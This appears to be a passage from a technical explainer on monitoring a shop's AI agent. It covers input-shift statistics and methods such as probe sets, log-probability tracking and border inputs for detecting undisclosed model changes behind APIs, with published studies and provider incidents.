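With an input monitor, the shop can notice that customers are writing about different things. It can't tell from their messages alone whether the agent still handles a given request as it did before. Either can change without the other, which gives four cases:

| | Agent handles comparable requests as before | Agent handles comparable requests differently |
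|---|---|---|
| Requests unchanged | An ordinary Tuesday. The monitor is silent, as it should be. | Someone rewrites the description of the refund tool, and the agent escalates cracked kettles that it used to refund. The monitor is still silent. |
| Requests changed | The shop starts selling garden furniture, and a third of the messages are about parasols and cushions. The agent looks up the orders as usual. The monitor raises an alarm. | A winter sale doubles the refund requests, and someone tightens the refund policy in the same week. The monitor raises an alarm, and staff may blame the sale for everything. |

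An input monitor's alarm can be useful even if the agent hasn't changed. When refunds grew from 20% to 40% of traffic in the earlier example, success fell from 90% to 85%, although the agent handled each kind of request as before. Requests about parasols can set off the same alarm without causing more failures.

### How far behaviour can move if only the prompts change

Suppose the model, its sampling settings and the environment stay fixed, and only the full prompts change. Behaviour can then move only so far. The limit uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

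$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|.$$

If order tracking falls from 50% to 40% of messages, questions about past orders stay at 30%, refunds rise from 20% to 30%, and the distribution of messages within each category doesn't change, the distance is half of (0.10 + 0 + 0.10), or 0.10.

Let $K(\tau \mid s)$ be the probability that the fixed agent produces trajectory $\tau$ from full prompt $s$, and write $PK$ for the distribution of trajectories that results from prompts with distribution $P$. Then

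$$\text{TV}(PK, QK) \le \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

When the distance is 0.10, the prompts from the two periods can be paired so that 90% of the pairs contain identical prompts. A fixed agent has the same chance of any action on both prompts in an identical pair, so only the other 10% of pairs can change the escalation rate or the true success rate. Neither rate can change by more than 10 percentage points. In the earlier example with this shift, success fell by 2.5 points.

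If escalations rose by 15 points instead, the change in requests could not fully explain the rise. The shop can't apply this rule strictly, though, because almost every message is unique. A sample therefore gives no usable estimate of the distance between the exact texts, and the distance between categories is only a lower limit on that distance.

### One character in the template

Suppose someone changes the separator between the worked examples in the template from a line break to a semicolon. Every full prompt after the edit differs from every full prompt before it, so the two distributions don't overlap. Their distance is therefore 1, and the bound allows any change in behaviour. The customers' messages haven't changed, so a monitor that reads only those has nothing to detect.

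Total variation also determines the best accuracy any classifier can achieve in telling the two periods apart. With equal numbers from each period, that accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\text{TV}$. For the change from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, it is 55%, as in the earlier classifier example. After the template edit, it is 100% for the full prompts and 50%, the same as guessing, for the customers' messages.

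The shop could run its monitor on the full prompts instead. A classifier that looks for the semicolon would raise an alarm at once, but it would also raise one after a harmless edit, or every midnight if the template inserts the date. An embedding monitor can miss the semicolon, because one character in a long prompt barely moves the vector. In a system like that of Gupta and colleagues, which counts how many texts fall into each cluster, nearly every prompt would probably stay in its old cluster, so the counts would hardly change.

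The bound allows a large change in behaviour but doesn't show that one happens. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of edit in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. They tried 30 punctuation marks and similar characters as the separator between worked examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

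GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators lowered the score far less than the 46-point gap suggests. The results also come from 2024 models answering exam questions, not from agents with tools.

On a set of common-sense questions, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (40 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (29.1 points). Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

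The shop can't just list the dangerous characters, either. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), the source of the earlier 76-point figure, Sclar and colleagues found that several formatting choices, including letter case, were associated with large differences in accuracy, but none predicted the differences by itself.

### Small distances, large effects

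Total variation treats two prompts as simply the same or different. A companion bound takes into account how far apart they are:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\,\big| \le L \cdot W(P,Q).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the agent's average score on full prompt $s$, for example its probability of success. $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the old prompts would have to move through the embedding space to have the same distribution as the new ones. $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the score, the largest change in $f$ per unit of distance between any two prompts.

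Suppose the new separator moves every full prompt by 0.01 and success falls by 5 points. Then $L$ must be at least $0.05/0.01 = 5$. With $L = 5$, the bound allows an average move of only 0.2 to change the success rate by 100 points, so a small reading on the monitor doesn't rule out a large drop in success. If $L$ were 0.1, the same move could change the rate by at most 2 points.

A prompt-sensitive agent has a large constant $L$ because its score can change a lot over a short distance. But the worst pair of prompts determines $L$, so even when $L$ is large, thousands of edits may leave the score unchanged. The bound also requires $f$ to stay fixed. If the monitor embeds only the customers' messages, the template edit leaves $W$ at zero but changes the score for each message, so the bound no longer applies.

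*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that when logits move by a given distance, the probabilities that softmax computes from them move by at most half that distance. In the earlier near-tie, each logit moved by 0.05, and the refund's share fell by 2.5 points at temperature 1, which is the limit. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes the constant from 1/2 to $1/(2T)$, and greedy decoding has no finite constant. At a temperature of 0.1, the same edit could move the share by up to 25 points.

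Nobody knows the constant for a whole language model. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) calls an exact calculation computationally prohibitive and instead multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer to get an upper limit. This limit quickly becomes too large to be useful, since 30 layers that each double a difference would allow a factor of a billion. The product also leaves out the fact that many layers add their input to their output. If such a layer's own operation has a constant of $L$, the sum can have a constant of $1 + L$.

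Liu and Chu avoid this problem by measuring the gradient near particular prompts. Their bound correlated strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so a local version of the bound is somewhat informative.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares embedding distance with performance, using system prompts that three automatic search methods had produced. The distance is cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Between distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the fitted correlation between two prompts' accuracies fell from 0.57 to 0.19 on AppWorld, a benchmark of agent tasks in everyday apps, and from 0.86 to 0.64 on FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms.

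Based on the AppWorld fit, two prompts 0.1 apart in embedding distance would typically differ in accuracy by at least 6.6 points, compared with 10.2 points for prompts far apart. Part of that difference is measurement noise, because each accuracy came from 90 tasks. The 58 prompts also differed in content, so the result is about system prompts in general, not just their wording. Still, a small embedding distance was a much weaker guarantee of similar accuracy for the agent tasks than for the labelling task.

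The model's own hidden states may be more informative. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), the paraphrase that hurt Llama-2-13B's performance most tended to be unusually far from the original question in the hidden states halfway through the layers. Larger distances also went with larger losses in performance. The shop could use this measure only if it had access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most models offered through a provider's API.

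### Why input tests can't detect a changed model

Any test on inputs alone is a rule $\Phi(X_1, \dots, X_t)$ that takes the customers' messages and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". The probability of an alarm depends only on the distribution of those messages. If the provider replaces the model overnight and customers write as before, that probability stays the same. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% a day still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm the next day, and more data or a better test statistic won't help it detect the change.

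The same reasoning applies to a refund program that starts to fail, a judge that becomes stricter, and concept drift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors rely on the fact that inputs and correct answers often change together, so they can't detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) treats unsupervised monitoring as detecting only changes in the inputs, which it calls *virtual drift*.

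In a live service, customers react to what the agent does, so a change in its behavior can eventually show up in their messages. Someone wrongly denied a refund may write again the next day, which raises the share of complaints. This signal comes late and covers only some errors, since few customers will complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

What the monitor misses also depends on what the shop counts as input. The prompt for the agent's second step contains the result of the order lookup, so a monitor that reads those later prompts could detect that delivery dates have gone missing.

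### Large shifts that do no harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, illustrate harmless shifts with two groups of points that a classifier has to separate. One group's share falls from 70% to 30%, which any input monitor should detect. But the groups lie far apart, so the error rate of the best classifier for the old mix rises only from about 2% to 3%. In a second example, the groups overlap heavily, and a rise in one group's share from 25% to 65% increases the error rate from about 13% to 23%. Both shifts change the mix by 40 percentage points, so the size of a shift alone doesn't show how much it will raise the error rate.

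Questions about parasols and kettles require the same order lookup from the shop's agent, so a change of topic shifts the embedding a lot but hardly affects the success rate. A new exception to the refund policy could affect the success rate a lot with little change in the embedding, because requests that fall under it may look just like the old ones.

People can't reliably judge which input changes will harm a model either. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Several visually obvious distortions, such as motion blur, did not consistently raise the error rate by 10 points, the limit they had set. Moving the digit within the frame did, although it arguably looks like the mildest change.

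### Alarms for harmful shifts only

The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose ignores the inputs and tracks errors. It needs the true answers for a sample from the accepted period and for at least some live cases, although the live answers may arrive late. From the accepted period, it computes an upper confidence limit $\hat U$ on the error rate. From live cases, it computes a lower limit $\hat L_t$ on the average error rate so far, which remains valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when

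$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

Suppose staff checked 1,000 requests in the accepted month and found that 10% had failed. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the upper confidence limit was about 2.5 points above the estimate, so the shop's limit would be around 12.5%. Adding a tolerance of 5 points gives a threshold of 17.5%. A rise in failures from 10% to 15% would then almost never raise an alarm, because it stays below the threshold. If failures rose to 20%, staff would have to check roughly 1,000 live requests before even an ordinary lower confidence limit exceeded the threshold, and more for a limit that allows for constant checking.

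An average over the whole past also reacts slowly. If the shop checks 50 requests a day and its failure rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 100 days, the average takes another 60 days to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test raises one. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate of each test. If the shop starts a test every day, a 5% error rate guarantees an average of only 20 days before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of a year, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.27%.

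Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the method for cases where nobody can check live answers. They train a second model on labelled data from the accepted period to predict from each input how large the main model's error will be. They then choose a cutoff and raise an alarm if the predicted error exceeds it on too many live inputs. The shop could train such a model on its 1,000 checked requests, and the model might learn that long disputes about several orders often go wrong.

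The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it still flagged 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the flagged cases had small errors.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on such wrongly flagged cases not becoming more common. Amoukou and colleagues argue that a big violation would need a shift aimed at precisely those cases. Improving an agent could cause such a shift. If the shop fixes how the agent handles long disputes and then receives more of them, the monitor will raise an alarm about requests that now go well. The monitor will also miss a new model's failures on simple lookups, because it still predicts the old model's errors from the customers' messages.

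A compromise is to check a few live cases and let another model estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does this and keeps a guarantee on false alarms. In the shop, the judge could supply the estimates. Suppose the judge fails 10% of a day's 2,000 trajectories. Staff check 100 of them and fail 14, while the judge failed 9 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is $10 + (14 - 9) = 15\%$. If the judge becomes stricter, the 10% and the 9% rise by about the same amount, so the corrected estimate changes little, as long as staff keep checking new cases.

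| Method | Labels from the accepted period | Labels from live traffic | Can detect a harmful change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input test | None | None | No |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Yes | None | No |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Yes | A few | Yes |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Yes, possibly late | Yes |

None of these methods needs access to the model's weights, but they do need someone who can label whether the agent did the right thing. Without such labels, false alarms are hard to avoid. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) calls false alarms the major drawback of label-free detectors, because noise is difficult to distinguish from a real change in the inputs.

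### What 192 real shifts show

The best evidence for input monitoring comes from a study by Seegmiller and Preum (ACL 2026), which compares pairs of models that share a base model but were trained on different prompts. Both models in a pair answer the same test prompts, and neither changes during the test, so behavioural drift does not affect the results.

Seegmiller and Preum started with about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models, and used only the first prompt and reply of each. They built 192 pairs of training and test conditions:

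- 64 pairs over time, with a model that learned from earlier prompts and faced later ones;
- 56 pairs between groups of users, sorted by when they first appeared and how much they wrote;
- 72 pairs between nine places, such as Tokyo, Paris and California.

They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For every pair, they compared the model from the "wrong" data with an *oracle*, the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test condition. Both answered 100 test prompts that neither had seen, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

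The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of contests the oracle won, not a fall in accuracy. It could approach 100% even if the oracle's answers were only slightly better on every prompt.

| Type of shift | Overlap of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
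| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random pairs of samples had an overlap of 0.96, so the prompts clearly shifted in all three cases. The shift over time had a modest effect on quality. The older model won 37% of comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each have won about 42%, given 16% ties. Its losses and the measured shift both tended to grow as the gap between training and testing lengthened. In these comparisons over time, an input monitor would have given a useful hint about when a model needed new training data.

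Prompt overlap predicted harm poorly across the three types of shift. Prompts differed least between user groups, yet the loss rate there was almost twice as high as for shifts over time. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of their contests at an overlap of 0.54. Shifts over time had the same average overlap but a loss rate of 44%.

The design may explain part of this. In the time comparisons, the two models' training data came from overlapping periods, so the models were more alike from the start. In the other comparisons, the oracle may have had an unfair advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they report that heavy users often sent variations of the same template. Both published sample prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed"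 story. If a few people wrote many of a region's prompts, the oracle was trained on near copies of the test prompts, which would help explain a result as lopsided as 88% to 1%.

The shop's agent runs on a general model that nobody fine-tuned on its customers' messages, so these loss rates don't apply to it. But other material can go out of date in the same way, such as the worked examples in the agent's prompt and the test cases behind its 90%. Seegmiller and Preum noticed in a small manual sample that later prompts were longer and contained more explicit formatting instructions. If the shop's customers change in that way, its old test cases will no longer represent them, and an input monitor is an easy way to find out.

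## How can a user tell that the model behind an interface has changed?

The shop rents its model through an API, an interface that takes prompts from the shop's software and returns answers. A monitor that reads customers' messages can't detect that the provider has replaced the model, but the shop can notice the change by sending its own prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

### Fixed prompts, repeated answers

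A *probe set* is a fixed list of prompts sent to the system at intervals. Because the prompts never change, a lasting change in the answers has to come from the system. The shop can run a two-sample test on the answers to each prompt, as it can on customers' requests. It needs several answers to each prompt from both periods, and it has to keep every prompt the same, character for character, including any date that a template inserts.

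A probe sent straight to the API covers the model, the software and hardware that run it, and any hidden instructions the provider adds, but not the shop's own system prompt or tools.

### The style of long texts

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from fixed prompts. They calculated about a dozen features of each text, such as word count, the share of words with more than six letters and how positive the text sounded. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each feature's distribution in two samples, with a Bonferroni correction when they used all the features together.

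The method needs only text. With 8,800 texts per sample, word count and the share of long words reliably separated the five OpenAI models in the study, all from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. The researchers mixed texts from an older model and its successor to imitate a switch that happens while the user is still collecting answers. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count distinguished 97% of the pairs in which the successor's share differed by three percentage points, but none in which it differed by two. Two fresh samples would probably show a more gradual decline, because the paired samples overlapped, which removed much of the chance variation. A sample of 11,000 texts is also expensive. It contains 1.2 to 3.1 million tokens, depending on which model writes it, and costs $14 to $37 at $12 per million tokens.

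The same approach can detect a hidden instruction. Dima and colleagues had a Llama model write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to the system prompt telling it to ignore the words "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, although individual reviews looked normal. A line about the brightest and happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but nobody could have inferred the second line's content from the lower score.

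### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) reduced the number of answers to a few hundred. The user sends 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia to continue, and collects an average of ten continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The user then compares this sample with a second one, taken either from the same API at an earlier date or, if the model's weights are published, from a copy that the user runs.

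The test scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

If each word is one token, "Your refund is on its way" and "Your refund is being processed now" score 3. The measure is crude because an extra word at the start of one answer would shift the others and reduce the score to 0. Maximum mean discrepancy then combines the average similarities within and between the two samples, and the p-value comes from repeated simulation or shuffling the answers.

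At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times in four. The changes were hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) in the summer of 2024. The endpoints covered four Llama models at nine providers, and 11 failed the test against Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from those weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results describe the market of two years ago, but the test is still a baseline for later methods.

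### Log-probability tracking

A sampled token reveals only which option the model happened to choose. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, or *log probabilities*. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
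2. Repeat this $N$ times in the accepted period and $N$ times now. In the main experiments, $N$ was 10.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of them, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response.
4. Average the log probabilities of each token within each period.
5. Average the absolute differences between the two periods over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

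Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March and have −0.54, −1.14 and −2.92 today. The absolute differences are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, so $S$ is 0.06.

Because these numbers fluctuate even between identical requests, a permutation test of the kind described earlier shows whether $S$ could be due to chance. With $B$ shuffles of the $2N$ responses, the p-value is

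$$\hat p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \ge S\}.$$

In the example, the probability of the most likely token fell from 60.7% to 58.3%. To detect that drop from sampled tokens at the usual significance level and power, the shop would need about 6,700 answers from each period. Ten log probabilities from each period can be enough if they fluctuate little compared with the difference between the periods.

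Shuffling assumes that the responses are interchangeable, so both samples should cover the same hours of the day.

Many users can't apply the method because their endpoint doesn't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a set of 290 slightly altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies for 1 to 512 steps, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining copies.

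The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. One baseline compares the models' accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
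| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap a lot, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. Model Equality Testing looks worse here than in its own study because many TinyChange alterations are much smaller than quantisation or a watermark.

The yearly costs match the price of one answer per prompt per hour, so at that price the shop would wait ten hours to collect ten new answers to each prompt. A complete test every hour would cost ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for log probabilities.

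Averages also hide large differences in sensitivity between the methods. When the researchers deleted weights from a model, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half the weights were deleted. The algebra questions reached it after one sixteenth were deleted, and log probabilities after at most one in 1,024. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices. In one Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

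### 189 endpoints over four months

Chauvin and colleagues also sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests at a 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they instead compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

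This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the weights. The raw count exaggerates the contrast with closed models, because most of the endpoints served open-weight ones. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, open-weight endpoints had about 1.1 suspected changes each per year and closed ones about 0.3. OpenAI's own endpoints had none. The difference probably comes more from the companies that run open models than from the models themselves.

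No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 are false alarms. The count also leaves out small changes, because an $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens shifted by a typical factor of 2.7.

### Border inputs

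For the remaining endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the first output token. The test relies on *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Their central theorem concerns a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how far a small change of the weights moves the output distribution, and the noise is the randomness of sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, so even the best test is hardly better than guessing. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the ratio grows without limit for almost every possible change of the weights, so a tiny change is easy to detect.

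The case of two tokens shows why. If $p$ is the probability of one of them, $T$ the temperature and $\Delta\gamma$ the change in the gap between their logits, the general formula reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,(\Delta\gamma)^2.$$

The table gives the factor in front of $(\Delta\gamma)^2$:

| Gap before the change | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ | $T = 0.01$ | $T = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
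| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 23.5 | 66 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.66 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A lower temperature amplifies any change in the gap, but it also pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1 unless the tokens are tied. With a gap of 0.5, the second effect soon outweighs the first as the temperature falls, and the model gives the same token before and after the change.

The theorem is about changed weights, but the same gap also determines how a model responds to a changed prompt. In the earlier near-tie, "issue refund" led "escalate" by 0.05, and one extra space in the refund policy reversed the greedy choice. A slightly different model could reverse it just as easily. Prompts that produce near-ties are therefore the best for detecting a changed model, but also the most fragile to run a business on. If the shop finds such a prompt, it should reword the policy until one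 action clearly leads, and keep the old version as a probe.

Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, though these should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small numerical differences between runs, which let the model output either of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Fully deterministic serving would probably make border inputs harder to find at temperature 0.

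Their procedure has two stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that give more than one answer. Sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference.
2. At each later check, sample each of the five prompts three times and compare the answers with the reference.

The experiments measure the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over five prompts. A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only the old or only the new answers. But when two tokens are equally likely, each prompt would give a false alarm on 25% of checks, because three new answers are all the same that often. If a model that used to alternate between two tokens now always picks one, the distance is 0.5 on every prompt. An unchanged model would produce that result on all five prompts about once in a thousand checks.

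On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that uses only text scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. With border inputs, the AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

With up to 2,000 candidate prompts, the search also found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. None of these endpoints cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the user never sees the first token. Border inputs for one model were essentially useless for another, so the shop would have to repeat the search after every planned upgrade.

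In a smaller survey, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has a public explanation in the changelog of the provider, Together AI. According to that changelog, on 29 January 2026 Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who kept requesting version 0.3 by name could then get answers from the new model.

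### A test on current models

TinyChange contains only small open models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It studies relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could save money by secretly serving a cheaper one.

The probes are five simple requests to choose from a short list, for example of numbers, letters or colours. Models have stable preferences in such choices, and the preferences differ between models. The user collects 1,000 answers per probe from the official API once, then 50 per probe from the relay at each audit. A chi-square test compares the counts for each probe, and the *Cauchy combination test* merges the five p-values $p_j$:

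$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan C.$$

A clear difference on one probe is enough to produce an alarm. If one probe has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

With 250 requests per audit, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models in the cost analysis. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But that success rate averages over 15 wrong models and one right one, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 93.75%. The result is good evidence that the method detects a complete replacement, but weak evidence about false alarms. Miao and colleagues did not test changes as small as those in TinyChange.

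| Method | What the user must see | New answers per test | Cost of these answers | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features | Text | 11,000 texts | $14–37 | 97% for a three-point change in a mixture of two models |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 of up to 50 tokens | Under $1 | Median of 77.4% for quantisation and watermarks |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 of one token | About $0.0002 | AUC of 0.915 on TinyChange |
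| Border inputs | First token | 15 of one token | About $0.0003 | AUC of 0.90 on extended TinyChange |
| Choice probes | Text | 250 short answers | $0.003–0.048 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for whole-model swaps |

The last column can't be used as a ranking because it mixes different measures and different changes. The shop should probably use log probabilities if its API returns them. Otherwise it could look for border inputs, and use choice probes if it finds none.

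### Faults at Anthropic

A real fault may affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

On 5 August, Anthropic began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

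On 25 August, a misconfiguration on another set of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers had masked one symptom in December 2024 with a workaround for temperature 0. Removing it exposed a deeper error, in which a fast approximate search sometimes dropped the most probable token. This error depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running.

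Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also blames noisy evaluations and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

A customer's probes would also have struggled to detect the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, no answer can become more or less likely by more than 0.8 percentage points. To detect a shift of that size in an even choice between two tokens, the customer would need about 60,000 answers from each period. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a probe account could have reached only healthy servers while some customers had trouble all day. The stray Thai characters would have been far easier to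 catch, because a single one in an English answer would reveal a fault.

Tracking log probabilities could also miss faults like the token-choice error, because log probabilities describe the options before the software picks one. Border inputs test that step, but only at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, and they suspect special rules for that setting. If the shop's agent runs at temperature 0.7, some of its probes should also run at that temperature.

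### Changes above the model

On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered users on X under a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite posts on X that blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The model's weights could have stayed the same throughout. Because the altered prompts belonged to the version of Grok on X, a probe of xAI's developer API might not have detected the changes.

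The three changes to Claude Code in 2026, described earlier, are a similar case. They also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and its Cowork product. Anthropic reports that it had fixed all three problems by 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. A daily probe of the API would correctly have shown no change throughout the six weeks, because the API was unaffected.

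The shop therefore needs to send some probes directly to the bare API and others through the agent software that handles customers' requests. If only the results from the second group change, the cause is probably in the software around the model.

### What an alarm leaves open

A changed model isn't necessarily worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, the distance accounted for only 39% of the variation. Two poor versions of a model can be far apart because they fail in different ways. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability survey may have been cosmetic. The names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a tokenizer update.

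The most sensitive tests are the least useful for judging whether a change is harmful. The shop chose its border input because the model's output for it is unstable, so a change of graphics processor can flip that output without altering any of the shop's refunds. Miao and colleagues also found that a different system prompt or sampling setting can trigger an alarm when the model is still the right one, and their test can't distinguish these causes from a replaced model.

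A test that finds no change is also inconclusive. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends a text, which might not change the first token. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" as a probe and send it to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this would be risky, since inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

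A pinned version name also does not guarantee that the system behind it is unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its name while up to 16% of its requests went to the wrong servers, and Together AI kept using the name of Mistral's version 0.3 after another model had replaced it. A name may identify the weights the provider intends to serve, but the answers also depend on routing, numerical precision and the code that runs the model.

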